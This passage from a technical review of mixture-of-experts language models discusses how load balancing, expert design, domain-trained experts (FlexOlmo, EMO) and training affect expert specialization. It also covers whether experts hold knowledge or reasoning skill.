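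The results from Qiu and colleagues are good evidence that the balancing batch affects selectivity, but weaker evidence that the experts specialize by subject. Micro-batch balancing discourages any uneven use of experts within a text, including unevenness that follows token type. If a program is full of equals signs, for example, the loss pushes the router to spread them over several experts. Relaxing the loss could just let the router sort tokens by vocabulary more freely. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly measured how often the model selects each expert.

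They suggest that micro-batch balancing partly explains why Mixtral and OpenMoE showed so little specialization by domain. It cannot be the whole explanation, because OLMoE also balanced within micro-batches, yet its expert use differed greatly between some domains.

In the 43-billion-parameter model, the larger batch made each training step take 5.8% longer, mostly because the load was spread less evenly across processors. Adding a very weak micro-batch loss reduced the slowdown to 2.6% and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795.

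### Balancing without a loss term

Developers can also balance the load without a balancing loss. They add a number $b_i$ to each expert's score $r_i$, and the router chooses the $k$ experts with the highest $r_i + b_i$. During training, they raise $b_i$ for experts that receive too few tokens and lower it for those that receive too many. This number affects only which experts the router chooses, because the routing weights still come from the original scores.

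This method has the same problem if developers measure the load over only a few texts. When Qiu and colleagues used it on their smallest model, perplexity was 8.521 with the load measured over four sequences and 8.080 with 512. With a balancing loss, it was 8.167 and 8.038. This supports the DeepSeek-V3 report's explanation that its model without a balancing loss specialized more because it did not have to balance each sequence. Qiu and colleagues note that DeepSeek's developers got similar results with a loss computed over the whole batch.

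These results fit the proof that a balancing loss makes the router ignore whatever all tokens in a batch have in common. In a micro-batch of legal text, that includes the subject, law.

### A test with known domains

Nobody knows the ideal routing for an ordinary model, so it is hard to tell how much the model would gain from better routing. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) built a small test in which they could prescribe the ideal routing. They used Wikipedia articles in eight languages and treated each language as a domain. Their model had one layer with 32 experts and used four for each token, so every language could have four experts of its own.

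Researchers trained a classifier to recognize a token's language and ranked the tokens by the classifier's confidence. They then built a "reference router", which sends the highest-ranked tokens to experts assigned to their language and lets the model learn where to send the rest. When this rule covered every token, the model did worse than any model with a learned router. It did best when the rule covered about half the tokens, beating every learned router they tried.

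Complete separation probably does badly because digits, punctuation and names occur in every language, and each language's experts would have to learn them from only a fraction of the examples. Some sharing is therefore useful even between domains as distinct as languages.

To measure how closely a learned router follows the domains, Falke and colleagues defined routing purity:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_d\, p(d \mid E_i)$$

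Here $p(d \mid E_i)$ is the share of expert $i$'s tokens that come from domain $d$, counting only tokens that clearly belong to one language. Purity is 1 if each expert receives tokens from a single language and 1/8 if every expert receives an even mixture. A second measure, utilization, is the sum of $\min(f_i, 1/N)$ over the experts. It is 1 when all experts are used equally and falls when some are underused.

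The team trained 98 models with four balancing methods, different balancing strengths, and balancing batches of 1 to 64 sequences. When the router had to balance each sequence separately, purity rose only when utilization fell. Larger batches allowed more of both, and models with more of both also predicted text better. The balancing method mattered much less than the batch size.

Limiting how many tokens each expert could process removed the advantage of specialization, because the busiest experts filled up and the model dropped tokens. With a strict limit, the models that strongly balanced expert load within each sequence performed best.

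Falke and colleagues then trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on ordinary data. Balancing over 64 sequences instead of 4 lowered the loss, most on mathematics and scientific papers. They interpret this as a benefit of specialization, but they could not measure purity because this data has no reference router.

The main limitation is the choice of languages as domains. The team wanted domains that the router could identify from a single token, so it mostly chose languages with different scripts. A router that responded only to token type could reach high purity on this test. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether medicine and law, which share many words, would benefit from separate experts.

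### Smaller experts and copied experts

The design of the experts also affects how they can divide the work. In DeepSeekMoE, Dai and colleagues split each expert into several smaller ones and use proportionally more of them for each token. For example, splitting each of Mixtral's eight experts in half would give 16 experts, with four active per token instead of two. This would raise the number of possible combinations from 28 to 1,820 without changing the amount of computation. The router can then combine several narrow experts instead of choosing a large one that has to perform many functions. DeepSeekMoE also has shared experts, which are meant to handle what most tokens need so that the other experts can specialize.

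Dividing a model into more, smaller experts improves performance, but with diminishing returns. OLMoE's developers compared models with the same total and active parameters and found that moving from 8 experts to 32 raised scores on two tests by about 10%. Moving from 32 to 64 added only 1 to 2%.

But a finer division need not follow subjects, as the strong effect of token type that Xue and colleagues found in DeepSeek-MoE shows.

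OLMoE's developers suspected that upcycling, which turns a trained dense model into a mixture of experts, had prevented domain experts from forming in Mixtral. Xue and colleagues saw an advantage in it. They reasoned that a router is less likely to rely on token type alone if the dense model has already learned to use context before the router is added. They proposed training a dense model on about 20% of the data, copying it into experts, and training the result on the other 80%.

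Both suggestions are plausible, but neither team tested them by training matched models and comparing their routing. OLMoE's developers did test how upcycling affects performance. They copied a dense model that had already trained on 2 trillion tokens into eight experts and trained it further. An otherwise equivalent model trained from scratch caught up after about 500 billion tokens and began to pull ahead at about 600 billion.

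### How early routing settles

If routing settles early, developers who want domain experts have to train for them from the start. Xue and colleagues compared OpenMoE's routing of tokens such as "ed" and "an" at several points in training and found that each token's preferred experts hardly changed. The preferences remained even after they cut code from 52% to at most 20% of the training data and switched from a mixture of training tasks, including filling in missing passages, to ordinary next-token prediction. They suggest that a token's loss rises when the router sends it to an unfamiliar expert, so training pushes it back to its usual one.

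The OpenMoE paper infers that the model learned its routing around the warm-up stage, the first part of training. However, the released checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) are 200 billion tokens apart, too far to show exactly when routing settled.

OLMoE's developers measured "router saturation", the share of experts chosen for a token at a checkpoint that the final model also chooses for that token. They too found that routing settles early in pretraining, the long first stage of training.

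Qiu and colleagues tested what happens if developers change the balancing batch partway through training.

| Sequences balanced together | Point of change | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 7.383 |
| 2, then 512 | Halfway | 7.322 |
| 2, then 512 | After 30% of training | 7.297 |
| 2, then 512 | After 10% of training | 7.283 |
| 512 | None | 7.199 |
| 512, then 2 | Halfway | 7.373 |

Switching to the large batch after only 10% of training gave just over half of the full benefit, which fits the idea that the router had already settled into routing patterns that were hard to change. But later training can still matter, since switching from the large batch to the small one halfway through removed nearly all of the advantage (last row).

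Experts can also keep changing after routing has stabilized. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* tracks the importance of individual neurons between successive checkpoints. For each domain and layer, the team ranked the neurons by importance at both checkpoints and computed the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They also ranked experts by the total importance of their neurons.

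| Stage | Model | Neuron rankings | Expert rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | OLMoE | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Pretraining | OpenMoE | 0.842 | 0.916 |
| First fine-tuning step | OLMoE | 0.972 | 0.989 |
| First fine-tuning step | Instella | 0.853 | 0.915 |
| All of post-training | OLMoE and Instella | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

Post-training is the later stage that turns a model into an assistant. In Instella, another open mixture-of-experts model, the rankings changed much more when the model first trained on example answers, and hardly changed after that. The correlations are medians, so the figures above 0.99 don't reflect that larger first change.

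Small changes between pretraining checkpoints added up. The neuron rankings at the first and last checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.337 for OLMoE and 0.450 for OpenMoE. The rankings often changed while routing stayed nearly the same. The team looked for steps between checkpoints in which at most 5% of the routing load moved between experts but the neuron correlation was below 0.90. They found 240 such steps in OLMoE, and 209 of them met both conditions again on separate text.

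The expert rankings may look more stable partly because each expert's score is a sum over its neurons, so random changes in individual neurons tend to cancel out. The amount of training between checkpoints also varies, so the correlations of 0.84 in pretraining and 0.99 in post-training don't show that a given amount of post-training changes the neurons less than the same amount of pretraining does.

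Some organization by domain appeared early and lasted. After 20 billion tokens, the sets of important neurons already overlapped much more within a domain than between domains, and this remained true even as which neurons ranked as important changed.

### Choosing the domains in advance

The most direct way to create domain experts is to train each one on its own domain. In Branch-Train-MiX, a method from 2024, developers make several copies of a dense model and train each copy separately on a different kind of data. They then combine the copies into one mixture-of-experts model, using each copy's feed-forward networks as experts and averaging the other parameters, such as those in the attention layers. Finally, they train the whole model on all the data, which teaches the router to choose among the experts. This stage also allows the experts to change and start processing data from other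 domains.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, removed the need for joint training so that organizations could contribute to a model without sharing their data. They started with a dense model trained on 1 trillion tokens of public web text. For each additional dataset, they made a layer with two experts, both copied from the public model. They froze one expert and the attention layers and trained only the other expert and its row in the router. Because every new expert learned to work alongside the same frozen one, the experts could work together without having trained together.

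Each expert's row in the router starts as an average of vectors that represent documents from its dataset:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{s \in S_i} e(s)$$

Here $S_i$ is a sample of the documents and $e(s)$ is a vector for document $s$, computed by a separate, existing model. Training then adjusts the row. To build the final model, the team puts all the experts in the same layers and stacks their rows to form the router's matrix. They also lower each new expert's score by a fixed amount, because during training it competed only with the public expert, not the other new ones.

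They compared several ways of training on public text, mathematics, code and educational text. The last column averages eight groups of tests, including the three shown.

| Model | MMLU | Mathematics | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 57.0 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 36.9 |
| Mathematics expert alone | 51.1 | 50.4 | 18.1 | 42.5 |
| Code expert alone | 30.0 | 6.0 | 22.4 | 27.5 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, adapted | 56.2 | 16.8 | 6.4 | 40.0 |
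| FlexOlmo | 59.9 | 50.7 | 17.3 | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same computation, half the data | 57.8 | 49.4 | 22.2 | 46.3 |
| Joint training, same data, twice the computation | 63.1 | 53.4 | 27.0 | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo kept the mathematics expert's ability while avoiding its losses elsewhere. It did slightly better on average than joint training with the same computation, but scored 3.7 points lower than joint training on the same data, and almost 10 points lower on code. Part of that gap may come from the extra computation used in joint training on the same data, rather than from training the experts together.

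Shi and colleagues did the final training stage of Branch-Train-MiX on public text only, to respect the limits on sharing data, so its score is not a fair test of the method.

Experts trained in complete isolation, without the frozen public expert to train against, worked poorly when combined. The average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8, and the mathematics score from 51.5 to 19.3. These figures are for a version without the optional final round of router training. So an expert that works well on its own may not be useful in a larger model.

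The team also built a version with eight experts, adding ones for news, creative writing, academic papers and Reddit. Its router tended to send text to the matching expert, though it often used the public one as well. Removing the news expert lowered the quality of generated news articles and had little effect on unrelated tasks, as we would expect if the expert were necessary for news specifically. However, the expert's contribution was modest. The complete model scored 80.7 on writing news, compared with 76.0 for the public model, which had no news in its training data.

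In FlexOlmo, only the news expert trained on the news data, so removing that expert is guaranteed to remove all of that data's influence, a guarantee ordinary models cannot offer. Removing an expert is not guaranteed to remove an ability, however. The mathematics expert alone scored 18.1 on code, compared with 1.0 for the public model, so a model without the code expert could probably still write some programs. Training experts on different domains separates their abilities only when training on one domain does little to improve performance in another.

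The design also uses more computation when it runs. The eight-expert model uses 20 billion of its 37 billion parameters for each token, while the public model has 7 billion in total. A three-expert version scored 52.8, compared with 49.8 for a dense model with the same training budget, but needed 2.5 times as much computation to run.

### Letting documents form the domains

Wang and colleagues designed EMO to develop groups of experts for different domains without domain labels. The tokens in a document usually belong to the same domain, so during training the router selects a limited pool of experts for each document and sends each of its tokens only to experts in that pool.

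The model first computes the routing probabilities $p_t$ for each of the document's $T$ tokens, as usual. It averages them over the document and puts the $d$ experts with the highest averages in the pool:

$$\mathcal{D} = \text{Top}_d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

It then sets the probability of every expert outside the pool to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1:

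$$\hat p_t(i) = \frac{p_t(i)}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{D}} p_t(j)} \quad \text{for } i \in \mathcal{D}$$

Each token then uses the $k$ experts with the highest rescaled probabilities. If $d$ equals $k$, every token in the document uses the same experts. If $d$ equals the total number of experts, the model is an ordinary mixture-of-experts model.

The table shows an invented three-token document passing through a layer with four experts, a pool of two, and one active expert per token.

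| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Token 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Token 3 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The pool consists of experts 1 and 2. Token 3 would normally go to expert 3, but now it must go to expert 1, whose rescaled probability is 0.32/0.42, or about 0.76. Expert 1 therefore learns to process a token that another expert would have handled. Over many documents, the experts in a pool learn to process all the tokens in such documents, including common words and punctuation.

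Balancing expert use within micro-batches made training unstable because it spread each document's tokens across experts, while the pool restricted them to a shared subset. Wang and colleagues therefore balanced over many documents, using a method proposed by Qiu and colleagues. They also chose a random pool size for each document, from 8 experts to all 127 available to the router. In smaller trials, a model always trained with pools of 32 scored 36.6% on MMLU when tested with 32 experts, but only 33.6% with all experts. With random pool sizes, the scores were 37.0% and 38.1%.

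EMO and an ordinary model with the same architecture were trained on the same 1 trillion tokens. Each has 14 billion parameters, uses 1 billion of them for each token, and includes one shared expert.

### What EMO's experts specialize in

To see what the experts had learned, Wang and colleagues took the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents and sorted the tokens into 32 clusters by their routing probabilities. An AI system then described the clusters. The ordinary model's clusters included prepositions, proper names and definite articles, while EMO's included health and wellness, news reporting, US politics and elections, and reviews of films, music and books. Most tokens from a document fell into the same cluster.

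That last result partly follows from the training method, which made each document's tokens share experts. But the method didn't require different documents about health to use the same pool. The model could have grouped documents by style or layout instead, so the grouping by topic is more informative than the fact that each document's tokens stay together.

A comparison of 24 human-labelled topics gave a similar result. The team averaged the routing probabilities for each topic and measured the cosine similarity between topics. Similarity was above 0.6 for most pairs in the ordinary model but below 0.4 in EMO, especially in later layers. EMO also separated the topics more like people would.

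### How well the subsets work

The stronger test is whether a domain's experts are sufficient on their own. Wang and colleagues used a small set of example questions to choose the most relevant experts for each group of subjects in MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, then deleted the rest. With 25% of the experts left, EMO lost about 1 percentage point and the ordinary model lost about 10. With 12.5% left, EMO lost about 3 points and the ordinary model about 15.

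The full ordinary model scores 42.4% on MMLU, so a loss of 15 points would leave it only slightly better than guessing. The model seems to have been trained with the larger balancing batch, since the team lists micro-batch balancing among OLMoE's outdated features. Relaxing the balancing is evidently not enough to make small sets of experts work on their own.

EMO's advantage held even with a simple method of choosing experts. Ranking them by average routing probability worked about as well as EASY-EP, and one example question with a few solved examples attached was enough to choose a good set. Wang and colleagues also tried to reproduce ModuleFormer, an earlier design with a similar aim, but their version did no better than an ordinary model.

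On MMLU's "other" category, which mixes unrelated subjects, subsets of EMO's experts scored lower than small models that the team had trained from scratch. This is what we would expect if EMO's abilities are in different groups of experts, since no small group could then cover a general test. The team left this category out of its averages.

To find out whether a model needs the pools from the start, the team took the ordinary model after 1 trillion tokens and trained it with pools for another 50 billion.

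| Experts kept | Pools throughout: MMLU | Pools throughout: GSM8K | Pools only at the end: MMLU | Pools only at the end: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 42.8% | 12.0% | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 11.7% | 38.8% | 11.3% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 12.2% | 35.4% | 9.9% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 6.9% | 32.1% | 7.3% |

Adding the pools late in training had the same effect, but more weakly. With a quarter of its experts, this model lost 3.5 points on MMLU, compared with 1.4 for EMO. Routing patterns learned early are therefore hard to change completely, but briefly training an ordinary model with a different routing rule can make it considerably more modular.

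### The cost, and what remains untested

Wang and colleagues describe the complete EMO as matching the ordinary model, but its scores are slightly lower on four of five sets of tests.

| Tests | Ordinary model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 |

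Any one of these differences could be due to chance. But when the team trained both models on only 130 billion tokens, EMO again scored lower on the same four and higher on MMLU. The restriction on routing probably does hurt performance slightly. One possible reason is that a token sometimes has to use an expert that suits it less well, as token 3 does in the example.

The tests of EMO's subsets measure whether a group of experts is sufficient for a subject when the attention layers and the shared expert are kept. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the group is necessary, for example by removing the health experts and checking whether the model lost its medical knowledge but little else. They suggest that developers could switch off groups of experts to block harmful uses, but a group can be sufficient for a subject even if other experts can also handle it, so blocking an ability requires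 evidence that nothing else in the model can replace the group.

They did try updating one part of the model separately, by taking out a subset of 32 experts, training it further, and putting it back in place of the original experts. The full model improved but did not do as well as the retrained subset on its own, perhaps because the router again sent some tokens to experts without the extra training. The team calls this a preliminary test and does not report scores or whether the change harmed other domains.

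EMO is also small, with 1 billion active parameters, and solves only about one in eight GSM8K problems, so its subsets preserve abilities that are limited to begin with. A larger model that reasons through long problems may need to combine more kinds of knowledge and skill, which could make a small pool of experts more restrictive. But it could also have many more experts to divide among domains. Wang and colleagues did not train a larger version, so it is unknown whether one would lose as little performance.

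## Do experts hold knowledge, skill or both?

Researchers who removed experts left the attention layers in place, so their tests could not remove anything stored there. To say what experts hold, we first need to know how much of the model is in them. We also need to distinguish knowledge (stored facts, such as a phone number) from skill (a procedure that works on new cases, such as finding a route on an unfamiliar map).

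### What every token shares

Muennighoff and colleagues published enough of OLMoE's dimensions to count its parameters. The model has 16 layers, hidden states with 2,048 entries and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. Each layer has four 2,048 by 2,048 attention matrices and 64 experts, each with three 2,048 by 1,024 matrices. Two embedding tables each have one vector per vocabulary entry. One turns tokens into vectors at the start, and the other turns the last hidden state into scores for the next token.

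$$\begin{aligned}
\text{attention} &= 16 \times 4 \times 2048^2 \approx 268 \text{ million}\\
\text{embeddings} &= 2 \times 50304 \times 2048 \approx 206 \text{ million}\\
\text{experts} &= 16 \times 64 \times 3 \times 2048 \times 1024 \approx 6442 \text{ million}
\end{aligned}$$

| Part | Parameters stored (millions) | Parameters active for one token (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 268 | 268 |
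| Embeddings | 206 | 206 |
| Routers | 2 | 2 |
| Experts | 6,442 | 805 |
| Total | about 6,920 | about 1,280 |

The totals match the published figures of 6.9 billion parameters overall and 1.3 billion active per token. Attention and embeddings together have 0.47 billion parameters, which is 7% of the model but 37% of the active parameters. The 37% is slightly too high, because the model looks up only one row of the first embedding table for each token. Without that table, the share is about 32%.

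*Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, a 2026 paper, gives a general formula that leaves out the embeddings and routers:

$$N_{\text{total}} \approx l d^2\Big(4 + \frac{3n}{g}\Big), \qquad N_{\text{active}} \approx l d^2\Big(4 + \frac{3k}{g}\Big)$$

Here $l$ is the number of layers, $d$ the size of the hidden state, $n$ the number of experts, and $g$ the ratio of $d$ to the number of neurons in an expert. The 4 stands for attention. In OLMoE $g$ is 2, so the brackets are 4 + 96 and 4 + 12. Attention therefore has 4% of the stored parameters but 25% of the active ones. Doubling the number of experts would roughly halve the 4% and leave the 25% unchanged. A very sparse model can have nearly all its parameters in experts while each token depends on the shared parts as much as it would in a model with fewer experts.

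Routing counts don't directly measure what the attention layers do, because every token uses the same attention matrices. The claim that a small committee of experts serves every subject also concerns only the routed part of the model. Only attention moves information between tokens, so a model with a completely separate set of mathematics experts could still rely on shared attention to follow a proof.

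In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) and feed-forward neurons from OLMoE and the dense model OLMo-7B. They tested the models on 906 word pairs, such as a country and its capital, and counted how often the right answer was among a model's top ten predictions. Removing the ten most important attention heads lowered OLMoE's score by less than 10% and OLMo-7B's by about half. Removing the most important 1% of feed-forward neurons lowered OLMoE's score by about 35% and OLMo-7B's by about 96%.

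The team concludes that sparse models store knowledge in a more distributed way. However, the two models had different training data, and OLMoE trained on twice as many tokens. The result for neurons could also arise because the router sends different facts to different experts. One list of top neurons would then miss many of the neurons that a particular fact depends on, even if each fact depends on only a few. Removing the top neurons for one fact at a time would test this.

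### Why more experts might not help with reasoning

Another way to find out what experts contribute is to add more of them while keeping the number of active parameters fixed. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) argues that this improves memory more than reasoning. The paper begins with proofs about a simplified one-layer model that sends each token to one expert.

Their reasoning problem uses a graph, a set of points called vertices, some of which are joined by edges. The model reads the list of edges and must say whether a path of exactly two edges connects a source to a destination. In other words, it must find out whether the two have a neighbour in common. Attention has to collect the relevant edges into one vector before any expert can work on them. For a graph with $|V|$ vertices and an input of $N$ tokens, the proof shows that a model with hidden states of size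 $m$ and $H$ attention heads can solve every case only if

$$mH \;\ge\; c\,\frac{|V|}{\log N}$$

for some constant $c$. The proof imagines two people who each have a list of neighbours and want to know whether the lists share an entry. In the worst case, they must exchange about as many bits as there are vertices. If attention's output is too small to carry that much information, nothing later in the layer can restore it, however many experts there are.

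A dense model of width $|V|$ can solve the problem by giving each vertex its own entry in the vector and using attention to average over the edges. A vertex next to both the source and the destination then gets twice the value of a vertex next to only one. A sparse model with $K$ experts and the same total number of parameters must be narrower by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, because the number of parameters grows with the square of the width. Once $K$ is larger than roughly $(\log N)^2$, the sparse model is too narrow to solve the problem.

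The theorem shows that extra experts cannot make up for a narrow shared vector. It does not show that experts are worse at reasoning than an ordinary feed-forward network, because the limit applies equally to a dense model of that smaller width. Real models have many layers and can write out intermediate steps, which the proof does not cover.

For memory, the problem is to learn an arbitrary yes-or-no label for each of $n$ random sequences. There are $2^n$ possible sets of labels, so a dense model needs a number of parameters roughly proportional to $n$ to be able to store any of them. A router can instead divide the sequences evenly, leaving each expert about $n/K$ to memorize. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the sparse model needs

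$$N_{\text{active}} \sim \frac{n}{K} + Km, \qquad N_{\text{total}} \sim n + Km$$

where $Km$ is the size of the router. With a million sequences, a width of 100 and 100 experts, the sparse model uses around 20,000 parameters per token, while the dense model uses around a million. Both have to store about a million.

### Phone books and shortest paths

Jelassi and colleagues then trained 12-layer models on two artificial tasks. In the first, a model memorized a phone book of up to 3 million invented names and numbers. The researchers looked for the largest book from which it could recall at least 90% of the requested numbers. Mixture-of-experts models did as well as dense models with the same total number of parameters, even when they used only 2 of 64 experts per token. One with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model ten times that size.

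In the second task, models trained on a million graphs and then had to find shortest paths in new graphs with 50 vertices. Adding experts helped little, while making the model wider helped consistently.

Results on ordinary text were similar. The team trained models with up to 2.1 billion parameters on about 65 billion tokens, one series on general text and one on mathematics. Scores on factual questions depended on total parameters, whether or not those parameters were in experts. On mathematics and common-sense questions, the mixture-of-experts models did worse than dense models of the same total size.

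That last comparison disadvantages the sparse models, since a dense model of the same total size does far more computation per token. When Jelassi and colleagues instead compared models with equal perplexity, the two kinds did about equally well on reasoning, and the mixture-of-experts models did better on facts. The training text also favoured recall, because it included Wikipedia three times and most of the factual questions were about facts in Wikipedia.

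### When adding experts makes reasoning worse

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found that adding experts can worsen a model's performance on mathematics tests. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens each. With the width and the number of active experts fixed, adding experts steadily lowered the loss and raised scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most likely continuation of a short passage. Performance on GSM8K and a related mathematics test, GSM-Plus, improved at first and then declined.

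Mathematics scores peaked at about 20 training tokens per stored parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for a model trained on 125 billion tokens. If a model grows past that size by adding experts, each expert gets little training. When each token uses two experts, the average expert processes 25% of the tokens in a model with 8 experts, but only 0.8% in a model with 256. A fact may need only a few examples, while a general procedure probably needs many varied ones. At the same number of tokens per parameter, models that used more experts per token did better at mathematics.

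Sampling 128 answers to each problem and taking the most common one raised scores, as did training the models further on GSM8K's practice problems with reinforcement learning, but the decline persisted in both cases. However, changing the learning rate and the initial parameters while keeping the number of experts fixed produced a similar gap between loss and mathematics scores, so the gap is not unique to adding experts.

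### How far the claim holds

The two studies disagree about what counts as reasoning. Jelassi and colleagues treat HellaSwag as a test of reasoning, while Nakamura and colleagues treat it as a test of memorization. If it is a reasoning test, one kind of reasoning kept improving as Nakamura and colleagues added experts. The claim that adding experts helps memorization more than reasoning is best supported for extreme cases such as phone books and graph problems, but most real questions need both facts and procedures.

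The amount of training also matters. OLMoE trained on 5.1 trillion tokens, about 740 per stored parameter, so its experts did not face the shortage of data that seems to have hurt performance on mathematics in the smaller study. Nakamura and colleagues say that with more data, the best design might be sparser even for reasoning. They did not test this, and Jelassi and colleagues trained on even less text.

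According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), the developers of Kimi K2, a much larger model with 1.04 trillion parameters, report that adding experts at a fixed active size kept improving performance as the model scaled. This does not settle the matter, because the survey discusses these gains in terms of loss, and in the study by Nakamura and colleagues, loss kept falling while performance on mathematics got worse.

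A follow-up from September 2026, *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues), strengthens the case about memory. It compares dense and mixture-of-experts models trained on a fixed number of tokens, varying how often the same text was repeated. With 80 million active parameters, dense models could be trained on the text eight times with little harm, while mixture-of-experts models began to do worse at four repetitions and fell behind the dense ones at 32. The damage depended on total parameters. A dense model with 200 million parameters was about as sensitive to repetition as mixture-of-experts models with 158 or 244 million in total, though those used only 80 million per token.

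Repetition also made individual experts harder to replace. In models with 128 experts per layer, removing one expert typically raised the loss on new text 2.3 times as much after 32 repetitions as after one. In models with 16 experts, it raised the loss only 1.1 times as much. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced both the overfitting and the dependence on single experts. With enough dropout, the mixture-of-experts models did better than dense ones even after 64 repetitions, so the weakness comes partly from how developers train these models.

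Nakamura and colleagues found that denser models also became better at programming once the active size was large enough. But the models in that study saw their Python code four times, and Jha and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models start to perform worse at that level of repetition. The sparser models' weaker programming may therefore come partly from memorizing repeated code rather than from a general weakness in reasoning.

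Removing certain expert neurons can ruin a model's performance on code and mathematics, so experts don't only hold facts but also carry out steps that skills depend on. This can be true even if adding more experts mainly adds room for facts, because the experiments measure what additional experts contribute, which may differ from what the existing ones do.

### Do dense models have similar divisions?

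If dense models divide their work in the same way, routing reveals that structure at least as much as it creates it. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) tested whether a layer of experts can imitate an ordinary feed-forward layer. The study recorded the inputs and outputs of one middle layer in each of three small dense models, the largest with 410 million parameters, as they processed Wikipedia text. New layers were then trained to reproduce the outputs. Some were small dense networks, and others had 10,000 or 100,000 tiny experts, with only a few active at a time.

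With the same number of active neurons, the layers of experts reproduced the outputs more accurately. This advantage largely disappeared when Boix-Adsera replaced the real inputs with random Gaussian vectors that had the same mean and covariance. The advantage therefore depends on how the model arranges its hidden states, and the extra stored parameters alone cannot explain it.

The proposed explanation is that each hidden state combines a few directions from a large dictionary, an idea that also underlies sparse autoencoders. Suppose every input lies along one of 1,000 perpendicular directions, and the layer only has to return its input unchanged. A mixture of 1,000 experts with one neuron each can do this with a single active expert, while a dense layer needs all 1,000 neurons. Gaussian inputs have no such structure. Boix-Adsera proves that a layer of experts cannot return them unchanged,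 even approximately, when the number of active neurons is less than half the input's dimension, unless the layer has an enormous number of expert combinations.

This is good evidence that sparse computation suits the hidden states of dense models, but it does not show that the tiny experts correspond to subjects or skills. These experts are also much smaller and more numerous than those in most real models.

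*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) describes a more direct way to look for functional groups in a network without experts. The researchers train the network on a complete task, freeze its weights $w_i$, and then learn a mask $b_i$ for one part of the task:

$$w'_i = w_i\,b_i, \qquad b_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

A penalty pushes each $b_i$ to 0 unless its weight is needed. The weights that remain are sufficient for that part of the task. The researchers then test whether these weights are also necessary by inverting the mask, which deletes them and keeps the rest. If only that part of the task uses these weights, the network should now fail at it but still perform the other part.

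The method works on individual weights, so unlike routing counts, it can include attention. Applied to a mixture-of-experts model, it could show whether the weights needed for mathematics are concentrated in a few experts or spread across the shared parts. One weakness is that learning a mask is a kind of training, so it may find a set of weights that can do the task even if the intact network does it another way.

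Routing probably adds some structure of its own. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, expert neurons tended to respond to single properties more cleanly than neurons in dense networks, although the search for the best neuron gave the experts an advantage.

### Different functions on similar inputs

Three studies from 2026 suggest that experts receive partly overlapping hidden states but process them differently. If each expert held the knowledge of one subject, we might instead expect different experts to receive clearly different hidden states.

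The weakest evidence comes from the experts' weights. *Shape Mutating Expert Compression* (2026) describes their weight matrices as nearly perpendicular, so that a single shared matrix can capture very little of their content. But two experts with the same neurons in a different order would compute the same function, even though their matrices would look unrelated.

*Geometric Asymmetry in MoE Specialization* (Liu, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the experts' functions. For each expert, Liu computed the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the output changes when the input changes slightly, and averaged it over a text. The cosine similarity between two experts' averages was between 0.03 and 0.09 in Mixtral and about 0 in Qwen1.5-MoE. Liu also found the five main directions of each expert's inputs and measured the angles between different experts' directions. On a scale where 0 means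 identical and 3.51 means perpendicular, the averages ranged from 2.06 to 2.69, so the inputs partly overlapped.

Liu gives no comparison with random matrices or directions, which would also be nearly perpendicular in such high dimensions. The texts were also short, at a little over 16,000 tokens each. In another experiment, on a three-layer model, sending every token to all the experts reduced the distance between their inputs from 2.46 to 0.48. This is expected because all the experts then receive the same tokens. Liu also does not make clear whether the experts kept the same weights in both versions, so the experiment is weak evidence that sparse routing makes their functions differ.

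*Beyond Geometric Complementarity* has better evidence, because it also measures prediction. The overlap it reports is between the inputs that experts receive, not between their outputs. For each expert, the researchers found the 128 directions in which its inputs vary most. They compared two experts by the angles $\theta_i$ between these sets of directions:

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{128}\sum_{i=1}^{128} \sin^2\theta_i}$$

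The distance is 0 for identical sets and 1 for perpendicular ones. In six models, the average distance between experts was 0.78 to 1.06 times the typical distance between one expert's inputs as a whole and small neighbourhoods within them. Two experts' inputs therefore differ in direction about as much as one expert's inputs differ among themselves.

However, the measure ignores the average position of each expert's inputs. Two groups of hidden states could be far apart but vary in the same directions, and they would count as overlapping completely. A router can use the difference in position to tell them apart, so the result does not rule out experts with separate regions of input.

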